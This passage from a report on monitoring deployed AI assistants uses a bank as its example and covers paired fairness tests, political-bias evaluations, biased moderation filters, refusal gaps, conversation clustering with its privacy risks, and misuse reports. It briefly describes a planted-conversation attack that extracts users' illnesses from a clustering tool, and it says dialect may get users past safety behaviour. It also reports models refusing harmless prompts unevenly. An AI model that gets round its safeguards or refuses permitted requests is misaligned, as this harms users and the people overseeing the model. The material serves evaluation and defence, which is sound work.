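The DPPL is 0.60 − 0.45, or 0.15. But the two groups do equally well at each loan size, and the overall gap exists only because half of group B applied for large loans. Clarify has a separate measure that accounts for such a factor. People can still disagree about whether the lender is fair. One person may be satisfied that similar applicants get the same decision, while another may ask whether the lender has a good reason to reject so many large loans. Hardt and colleagues leave the choice of measure to human judgment.

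When Clarify monitors a gap after launch, it raises an alert only if the 95% confidence interval for the new data lies entirely outside the lender's acceptable range. This reduces false alarms when only a few applications have arrived.

### What chat logs lack

A chat log usually contains neither a group label nor a decision. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. A name is also an unreliable guide to gender or ethnic origin. A bank knows more because its customers log in. It has their ages and can see which language they write in, but it probably has no record of their ethnic origin or most disabilities.

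The assistant's answers also lack a decision to compare, since an explanation of a fee is neither an approval nor a rejection. The bank can record a yes-or-no outcome instead, such as whether the assistant refused, a guardrail blocked the message, or the customer had to phone. This would still miss answers that are polite and correct but less useful. Different groups of customers also ask about different things, so a gap in refusals may have the same innocent explanation as the gap in the loan example. For example, if the assistant is supposed to refuse tax questions and Turkish-speaking customers ask more of them, it should refuse those customers more often.

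### A paired test for the bank's assistant

Paired prompts get around these difficulties. The tester writes the group into the prompt and keeps everything else the same. The bank could take 1,000 typical questions, send each one once from "Anna Brandt" and once from "Ayşe Yılmaz", and record whether the assistant helps or refuses. A proper test would use many names for each group, in case the model reacts to one particular name. Suppose the results are:

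| | Turkish name: helps | Turkish name: refuses |
|---|---|---|
| German name: helps | 900 | 40 |
| German name: refuses | 20 | 40 |

The assistant refuses 6% of questions with a German name and 8% with a Turkish one. The bank can learn about the effect of the name only from the 60 pairs with different outcomes. If the name made no difference, the assistant should refuse only the German-name question in about 30 of these pairs and only the Turkish-name question in the rest. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the name probably matters.

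The same refusal rates would be weaker evidence without pairing. If 1,000 customers with German names and 1,000 with Turkish names had each sent one question of their own, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The two groups might also have asked different questions, which could explain the gap.

The bank should also run a control that swaps names within a group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that prioritise emergency patients, did this, for example swapping "Keisha" for "Aaliyah", both Black women's names. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, even at settings meant to prevent this, so the control shows how much variation to expect. If swapping "Anna Brandt" for "Julia Becker" changes 58 outcomes, 30 one way and 28 the other, the assistant is inconsistent but shows no preference between those names.

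Someone at the bank then has to read the 60 pairs. If most of them are tax questions, the assistant may be right to refuse them, and the fault is that it sometimes gives tax advice to customers with German names.

The replies may also differ in the 900 pairs where the assistant helped both customers. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) looked for such differences by training classifiers to predict the user's group from the reply. If a classifier does better than chance, the replies differ systematically, but the bank still has to find out whether the difference matters. An LLM judge can compare the replies more directly, and OpenAI used one to study how replies vary with the user's name.

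### User names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues took the first message from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They tested six older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on 1.1 million prompts covering 66 common tasks. They used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

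At first, the researchers told the judge which answer went with which group, and it labeled almost any difference harmful, sometimes even after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid which group each answer went with and asked the judge to identify which answer would stereotypically go to which group. They also showed it each pair in both orders, because the order can affect its choice.

Chance can produce a stereotypical pair even when the name has no effect. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. The study's measure subtracts one from the other:

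net rate = share of stereotypical pairs − share of reversed pairs

Here that gives 25% − 25% = 0.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on random English prompts for every model. It was highest in open-ended tasks such as story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and the other models stayed below 1%. The judge's ratings showed no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. Final models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower than the same models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

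Rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written. The bank should therefore put test names where its own application puts real ones.

The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. The judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender, but at 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The study covered only English, two genders and four racial groups. It couldn't detect bias triggered by the way people write or the subjects they raise, because both answers in a pair replied to the same message.

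### Stated identity, dialect and changing models

Later tests looked at other signals of identity. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B the same 30 career questions as eight invented people, who each stated their age, gender and whether they were immigrants. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used cautious words such as "might" and "could" more often with younger men. A bank that compared only refusals would have missed this difference. But counting words can't show whether the extra caution made the advice worse.

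Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect on model responses in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two models to complete about 2,200 sentences on sensitive subjects. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others made the request in African American English or Singapore English. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, but Gemma-3-12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White.

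Only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals declined outright. The rest were evasions rather than safety refusals; some, for example, asked for the full prompt when the user had already given it. A customer who gets an evasion still receives worse service.

Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect gets users past a model's safety behaviour, but their data doesn't show this clearly because the dialect prompts also left out the statement about race, sex and job. When neither set of prompts included that statement, African American English led to 116 evasions and plain standard English led to 95, which is a small difference.

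The results of a paired test can also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Every model favoured graduates of elite universities each time. But after a year, only one of the four original models was still available under the same name and by the same route, and its preference had shrunk by about a fifth. Suppliers gave at most six months' notice of changes, and sometimes none. The bank should repeat its test whenever the supplier announces a new model, and run a smaller version every month to check for unannounced changes.

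### Political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 American political and cultural topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative. An LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
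- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. The models showed little bias on neutral questions, more on charged ones, and the most on questions with charged liberal wording.

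OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on how many biased answers the judge misses, which OpenAI doesn't report, and on the score at which an answer counts as biased. A cut-off is needed because even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero.

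OpenAI wrote the standard, and one of its models did the grading, so outside tests are important. Anthropic has tested each of its models since February 2025 with pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing political sides, and it has also applied the method to other companies' models. Harrison (2025) reports on a Stanford study that asked Americans what they thought of models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, although many models could be prompted to give answers that users found more neutral.

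The Stanford and OpenAI results are compatible because the two studies define bias differently and tested different answers. OpenAI checks answers against written rules, while the Stanford researchers asked readers for their impressions. An answer could follow every rule and still seem slanted to most readers. The bank would need a third definition. OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal to discuss politics as bias, but the bank may want its assistant to refuse all political questions, and would be concerned only if it refused questions from one side more often.

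### Detectors that make more mistakes for some groups

Biased detectors are an old problem. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. The people who labelled the data were part of the cause. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so a detector can agree closely with its labels and still be biased.

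Commercial services had similar problems in 2024. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five of them with over five million queries, using Dixon and colleagues' method for comparing a classifier's accuracy across groups. On one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Most of the services also missed a lot of hate speech against disabled people. The bank should measure false positives and recall for each group, since a detector can silence some people and fail to protect others.

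A prompt's dialect can affect how often filters flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 image requests in five English dialects and ran them through three text filters. One filter, NSFW-T, flagged 16% of harmless requests in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30% of harmful requests in standard English, 27% in African American English and 25% in Jamaican English.

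Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unusual text. They added enough random typos to the standard requests to change their embeddings as much as dialect did, but the typos didn't have the same effect. Retraining NSFW-T on equal numbers of examples from each dialect largely removed the gap. However, a language model wrote the dialect versions, and real speakers may write differently.

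Mentions of identity can also affect a detector. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran three guardrails on sentences from the web.

| Sentence mentions | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by MD-Judge | Flagged by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19% | 31% | 42% |
| Women | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| Cisgender people | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Transgender people | 38% | 48% | 68% |
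| Central American people | 96% | 66% | 99% |

These gaps suggest more than the study can prove. The sentences weren't paired, and an older filter had already flagged every one of them, often for sexual words. Web pages may mention women in sexual advertisements more often than men, in which case even a fair detector would flag more sentences about women. Two student annotators would have kept 91% of the text the guardrails flagged. This suggests many false alarms, but the annotators were deciding whether to remove text from training data, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

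A clearer policy may not help much. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use with pride or affection. None of the systems reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions. If the bank adds a sentence about fairness to its judge's instructions, it should measure the error rates again rather than rely on better-sounding explanations.

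### Refusals by group and language

Whether a refusal harms a group depends on the request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted 41 groups into 800 requests for hateful text and tested three models from 2024. The models refused more often when the requests targeted Mexican, Jewish or Muslim people than when they targeted American or Taoist people. Every request should have been refused, so the groups with low refusal rates got less protection. For harmless requests, a high refusal rate disadvantages a group. A chart that combines both kinds of request could therefore show equal refusal rates for two groups that the assistant treats very differently.

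In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. About 62% of the English refusals concerned race or ethnicity, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to particular English words. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that Claude and GPT models tended to be safer in English than in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek tended to be less safe in English.

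Poor writing can also distort comparisons of refusal rates between languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that a garbled reply in an African language can look like a refusal, which makes a model seem safer than it is. The bank should have Turkish speakers read a sample of Turkish replies before it compares refusal rates with those in German or English.

### Should the bank guess its customers' groups?

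A bank could look for unequal treatment in real traffic by guessing each customer's gender or ethnic origin from their name or messages. The main objection is privacy. Customers who ask about a fee haven't agreed to have these traits guessed, and the guesses could leak or be used in marketing or lending decisions. The GDPR forbids processing data that reveals ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

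The guesses may also be wrong. Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey in which 19% of job applicants had changed their names because of concerns about discrimination. The model that Zaman and Garimella used to guess traits from chat histories misclassified half of the women as men. Suppose the assistant refuses 6% of women's requests and 3% of men's, with equal numbers of each, and a tool labels half of the women as men but labels every man correctly. The refusal rate would be 4% for users labeled as men and still 6% for those labeled as women, so the bank would see a gap of two percentage points instead of three.

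Errors that depend on what people write would be even harder to correct for. If the tool recognises women mainly when they mention childcare, the bank will in effect be comparing questions about childcare with other questions. It could find a gap where none exists, or miss a real one.

Supporters of inference reply that a bank that never looks at groups can't discover that it treats them unequally, and that ignorance protects the bank more than its customers. They can also point out that an audit needs only totals. A program could guess each customer's group, add one to that group's count and immediately delete the guess, so nobody could look it up later. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate or give customers a choice.

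Paired tests avoid the privacy problem because the customers are invented. These tests and comparisons by language and age, which the bank can make without guessing, are the best place to start. But paired tests can't show how the assistant treats the questions that real customers ask in their own words, so supporters of inference are right that this approach leaves a gap.

Asking volunteers to state their group would fill much of that gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 3% and 6%, the bank would need about 750 exchanges from each group, or more if several come from the same customer. Volunteers may not be typical, and customers who already distrust the bank are probably the least likely to take part. Even so, 1,500 exchanges with reliable labels would be more useful than a million with guessed ones, because the bank could not tell how much of a difference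 in the larger set came from the guessing.

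## Usage patterns in deployed systems

A bank can find unequal treatment just by comparing many exchanges. It can also find patterns of use that come from people misusing the assistant or that show customers need something the bank hasn't planned for.

| Pattern | What one exchange looks like | What many exchanges show |
|---|---|---|
| One task split over many accounts | A customer asks whether a $900 transfer abroad needs extra checks | Forty accounts each ask about a different amount or country |
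| Automated traffic through the chat window | An ordinary question about exchange rates | The same account asks it every 30 seconds, day and night |
| A new use nobody planned for | A customer pastes in a letter from a landlord and asks what it means | Hundreds of customers a week use the assistant to understand official letters |
| A slow rise in distress | A customer asks to delay a loan payment and says he can't sleep | Such messages increase by half over six months |

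A slow rise is easy to miss even with good counts. Suppose 50 of the bank's 50,000 daily messages show distress, rising steadily to 75 over 26 weeks. The weekly total goes up by about 7 each week, but chance alone typically moves a total of 350 by about 19. If the bank compared each week only with the one before, it would probably never notice the rise. If it compared the latest week with the first, it would see 525 messages against 350, far more than chance could explain. The comparison is valid only if the detector stayed the same throughout.

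### How Clio groups conversations

Nobody builds a detector for a use that nobody has thought of, so a company first needs a way to see what people are doing. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in six steps:

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Software computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. A language model writes others, such as a one-sentence summary of the request, with instructions to leave out private details.
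2. **Embed.** Software converts each summary into an embedding.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. There can be thousands of clusters.
4. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
5. **Summarise.** A language model reads a sample of each cluster's summaries and writes a title and description. Another model call checks these for private information and removes any cluster that fails.
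6. **Arrange in a hierarchy.** A language model groups similar clusters under broader headings.

Anna Brandt's question might go in a cluster called "Explain how tax applies to savings and rental income", under the heading "Give financial guidance". Because Clio clusters summaries of the text, it can group requests that people word differently. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

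To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. But the researchers gave Clio the list of subjects, so these figures are only weak evidence of whether it would discover a new one. Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% accurate. When a long conversation covered several topics, the summary sometimes left some out and usually kept the more harmful ones. This is useful when searching for misuse, but it can make ordinary traffic look more harmful than it is.

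The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. A language model rated about 10% of them as containing private information, but only 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The last result is less certain because each description covers a whole cluster of conversations, so there were fewer descriptions to test. If each cluster contained about 100 conversations, there would be only 50 descriptions, and finding no leaks in 50 rules out only leak rates above about 6%.

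Clio found misuse that was not apparent from single conversations. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also found a group of accounts using an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

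It also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Analysts looked for clusters where the classifiers' flag rate differed sharply from a language model's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. They found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexual content. A bank could use the same comparison to check whether its classifier keeps flagging fraud victims. The comparison would miss subjects on which the classifier and the language model make the same mistake.

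Clio can't find a single extreme case, because it reports only on groups. If five conversations a day suggest suicidal thoughts and the minimum cluster size is 50, it takes ten days of traffic to collect enough for a cluster. Even then, k-means may scatter them among clusters about debt and insurance.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check on cluster descriptions, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The reassuring privacy results therefore apply to Clio as a research tool, not to the way Anthropic used it to catch spammers.

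### Later systems and attacks on them

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a trial in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote their own questions but received only cluster descriptions and counts.

OpenAI used fixed labels for its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), software first removed personal details, then five language-model classifiers chose from lists of up to 333 labels. OpenAI published only results that combined data from 100 users. Fixed labels reveal less about individuals than free-text descriptions, and a company can compare them from month to month, but they miss any use that isn't on the list.

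These safeguards usually work, but they aren't guaranteed to. Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, which they had filled with real public chats and invented medical ones. By planting conversations, they learned the target's illness in up to 65% of cases, and they were almost always right when they named one. Clio's privacy check didn't reject any of the 163 descriptions that revealed an illness. The attack succeeded less often as the dataset grew, and with Claude models and 100,000 chats, it worked on 2% of targets.

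Anthropic considers such an attack impractical. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released clusters and failed. Anthropic also argues that an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking, and that random sampling would select few of the planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test for planted conversations, and that outside researchers and their acquaintances would know the details of a study. A bank's customers have to prove their identity, which makes planting harder, but the bank has less traffic, so each planted conversation would make up a larger share of the data. The bank can avoid most of the risk by not publishing its cluster descriptions.

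### What differential privacy adds and costs

Differential privacy replaces such arguments with a mathematical limit. In plain terms, a published result must be almost as likely without any one person's data as with it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply this to two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one conversation. For any set of possible results E, the system M must satisfy:

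Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, including Brandt's conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and even if the language model fails to leave out private details as instructed.

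Systems achieve this by adding random noise. A common method changes a count by up to 3/ε in either direction 95% of the time, or by up to 30 when ε is 0.1. If 1,000 conversations in a month concern tax, the bank might publish 985, which is still useful. If five concern a new kind of fraud, it might publish 25 or −12. The noise distorts counts most for small groups, which are often the ones that monitoring is meant to find.

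Urania adds noise to a process like Clio's. It computes noisy cluster centres and sizes, discards clusters that seem too small, and makes a noisy count of the keywords in each remaining cluster. A language model then writes the descriptions from the keywords alone. The table shows how many of the topics found without privacy protection Urania still found. Each total is the sum of the ε values for Urania's separate steps.

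| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high" setting allows a factor of about 148, so Urania loses most topics in exchange for a fairly modest privacy guarantee. An LLM judge preferred its descriptions to the unprotected ones 62–70% of the time, but rated both very poor on average. Weak settings may still help against real attacks. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania set to an ε of 25, their guesses with Claude models were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio.

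Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so if Brandt had ten conversations, her total ε could be ten times as large. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) solves this by capping each person's total contribution before adding noise. The method counts concepts from a list fixed in advance, so it allows comparisons over time but can't discover new uses. Razeghi tested the user-level protection on product and restaurant reviews, not on chats.

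Google already protects each user's data as a whole in Recorder, its audio-recording app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that the phones of users who have opted in encrypt transcripts before sending them. Protected hardware decrypts them only for approved programs, whose code anyone can inspect. A small language model assigns each transcript a topic, and Google receives only noisy totals, with an ε of 1 per user. According to slides published by USENIX (2026), the system still processes only up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, and speed and memory constraints make it hard to use larger models.

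Differential privacy adds noise to totals so that nobody can trace them back to individual accounts. A bank could therefore use it for reports on what its customers ask, but would need another method to catch a network of spammers.

### Signals that need no reading of text

An ordinary trace contains some useful signals. In *Monitor, troubleshoot, improve, and secure your LLM applications with Datadog LLM Observability*, Sobolik, Eom and colleagues describe a commercial tool that tracks request volume, errors, response times and token use. A bank can calculate similar figures for each account, but every signal of misuse also has innocent explanations.

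| Signal | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High request rate | A program is using the chat window | The app resends messages after losing its connection |
| Unusual length | Someone is using the assistant as a free general chatbot | A customer pastes in a long letter |
| Repetition | Several accounts follow the same script | Customers click on a question that the app suggests |
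| Activity at all hours | A program never sleeps | A couple shares an account, and one of them works nights |
| Many refusals | Someone is looking for a way around the guardrail | The guardrail keeps misreading a customer's dialect |
| Links between accounts, such as a shared device | One person controls them all | A family shares a tablet, or a carer helps several customers |

Message timing can separate people from simple programs. Suppose the gaps between one account's messages are 30, 31, 30 and 29 seconds, and another's are 12, 95, 7 and 240. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives about 0.02 for the first account and 1.06 for the second. The first is probably a program, though its author could easily hide this pattern by adding random delays.

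The bank can find repeated messages by comparing keyed hashes, without storing the text. This catches only exact copies, because changing one word produces a completely different hash. Several of the abusive groups that Clio found varied their requests enough to evade simple text matching.

Investigating users based on how many refusals they receive can turn a small bias in a guardrail into a large one. Suppose a bank's guardrail wrongly refuses 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 3% in a dialect, and the bank investigates anyone with at least four refusals in a month. Among harmless customers who send 50 messages a month, it would investigate about 0.2% of those who write in standard English and 6% of those who write in the dialect, a more than thirtyfold difference.

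Criminals can also gain access to a trustworthy account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A bank should therefore compare each account's activity with its own history as well as with other accounts. This is less intrusive than reading messages, but usage records can show when a customer is awake, which is still personal data.

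### How common disclosures and signs of crisis are

Estimates of how often people reveal personal information or show distress depend heavily on what the researchers count.

| What was counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Information that could identify a person, small group or organisation (Tamkin and colleagues) | About 10% | 5,000 Claude conversations, 2024 |
| Personal information (Zaman and Garimella) | 34.5% | 1.24 million messages from donated ChatGPT histories |
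| Signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users, 2025 |
| The same (OpenAI) | 0.05% | ChatGPT messages in a week, 2025 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Weekly ChatGPT users, 2025 |
| Work that affects others or is hard to undo (Stanford) | Over half | About 250,000 Claude conversations, April–May 2026 |

The first two rows don't show that ChatGPT users reveal more than Claude users. A message such as "I'm 34 and have two children" contains personal information but wouldn't identify anyone. Early studies of disclosure, such as Mireshghallah et al. (2024), relied on public chat logs. Outsiders can check results from these logs, but the people in them may not be typical. For example, Anthropic found that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic.

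OpenAI published its crisis estimates in October 2025. Gizmodo calculated that the figures for suicidal planning or intent amount to about 1.2 million people and nine million messages a week. According to Platformer, another 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These estimates are based on signs in text rather than diagnoses. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's caution that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure.

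Detector error could greatly change these figures. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless messages would produce OpenAI's message figure even if nobody was suicidal. As with OpenAI's estimate of political bias, correcting the figure requires the detector's error rates. If 0.05% of the bank's messages suggested suicidal thoughts, it would receive 25 of them a day, though its customers may confide less than ChatGPT's users.

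The Stanford researchers found that people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. This suggests Brandt's tax question is fairly normal to ask a chatbot. But the result depends on Claude's judgment of what counts as consequential.

Anthropic warns researchers not to use open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one. For example, when asked "What is this customer worried about?", it might find a worry even in "When does my branch open?" Cluster titles also tend to describe the worst conversations in the group, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends fixed categories that include an option such as "nothing notable". It also notes that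 the 2024 accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not users' emotions. A bank that used such a system to count distressed customers would need to test separately how accurately it identifies distress.

Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because companies control the data. In the 2026 trial, Anthropic altered or removed clusters covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations in each study, partly to avoid publicising how users got around its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions, because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the clusters misleading. Both decisions may have been sensible, but the researchers couldn't check because they couldn't read the conversations.

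### What misuse reports can't show

AI companies also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators had identified them.

Several cases depended on evidence from outside the chat logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), investigators linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user whose accounts of harassing Chinese dissidents matched activity that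 investigators found online. A bank could likewise learn of misuse from the police or another bank before its own detectors flagged it.

Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious AI uses* (2026) notes that people may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A scammer could write his messages with one model, translate them with another, and ask a bank's assistant only how long a transfer takes.

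The published cases aren't a representative sample either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations in the report, but most cyber misuse may not work this way. A rise in bans would be just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect more misuse or better detection.

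A company can't estimate how many abusive accounts it missed from a count of banned accounts alone, but it can make a rough estimate by comparing two independent sources. Suppose a bank's detectors find 300 abusive accounts, and outside tips lead to 60, including 20 the detectors had already found. The detectors caught a third of the accounts known from tips. If they caught a similar share of all abusive accounts, the true total may be near 900. This estimate would be too low if conspicuous accounts tend to attract both tips and flags.

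Comparisons between good and bad uses may similarly undercount the bad ones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Potential victims openly ask whether a message is a scam, while scammers have reason to hide what they are doing, so the true ratio is probably lower.

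### The surveillance objection

A company has to analyse every user's conversations to find forty accounts that are working together. Most of those users have done nothing wrong, and many have told a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a colleague. Critics can object that this is surveillance even if no employee reads the conversations, because people may stop asking about debt or illness once they know software is sorting their questions. A system built to find spammers could also find political dissidents if a future owner or a government wanted it to.

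Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio could threaten civil liberties if misused, and that it might expose sensitive facts about a community without naming anyone in it. In its defence, they point out that similar clustering tools already existed, that Anthropic restricts access to the results, and that it doesn't ban accounts based on clusters alone. They also consulted civil-society groups and published their methods so that users would know about the system.

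These defences rely on Anthropic keeping its promises. In a safety investigation, authorised staff can trace a cluster to an account and read the conversations. Anthropic's assurance that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual's behaviour therefore holds for its aggregate research but not for these investigations. Google's design for Recorder lets outsiders check what the software does, so users don't have to rely on a promise alone, but Google cannot use it to investigate individual users.

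Asking users for consent would partly address the objection. METR's study used only Claude Code conversations from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. But spammers are unlikely to agree, so a company can't rely on consent to find misuse.

A bank's customers probably expect it to watch their payments for fraud and money laundering, but they may not expect it to analyse what they say about a divorce. The bank could use differential privacy or fixed labels for its routine reports, and start its searches for misuse with traffic signals. Staff would read messages only if a group of accounts looked suspicious and a second person had approved the search, and the bank would record who read what. This would miss some misuse that a search of all the text would find, and the bank should tell its customers which approach it uses.

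## Practitioner surveys and incident reports

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish some of what they learn from their users' conversations, but most companies that run an assistant publish nothing. A bank that wants to know how other companies monitor their assistants has to rely on what vendors advertise, what developers tell researchers, and which failures become public.

### The evidence behind monitoring products

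For their November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues started with 7,186 search results and ended with 94 sources. Of these, 37 are academic papers and 57 are grey literature, mostly product websites and preprints. Sixteen of the 94 report what practitioners do and struggle with, and the other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The table shows how developers tested these approaches and tools.

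| Evidence offered | Academic papers | Grey literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Test in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Nearly four in five of the grey literature sources offer no formal evaluation, compared with one in eight of the academic papers. This matters most for prompts, because 46 of the 50 sources on generative AI are grey literature and 33 are product websites.

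Vendors often give adoption figures. Sentry, for example, reports that over 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product, with a 10–15% gain in productivity and incidents resolved 20–30% faster. To judge these gains, a bank would need to know what Sentry compared the engineers with.

Naveed and colleagues included only approaches that practitioners had built or used, and a good benchmark result alone wasn't enough to get a paper in. That rule excludes much of the research on detectors, so the review doesn't show that prompt detectors are untested. A bank can use the 45 sources to judge the evidence behind tools that companies sell or use, though some vendors may also have run tests that they never published.

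The review also counts how many sources report each of 19 problems and how many present something that addresses it. The table shows six of the problems.

| Problem | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between monitoring goals, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Correct answers arrive late or never | 15 | 8 |
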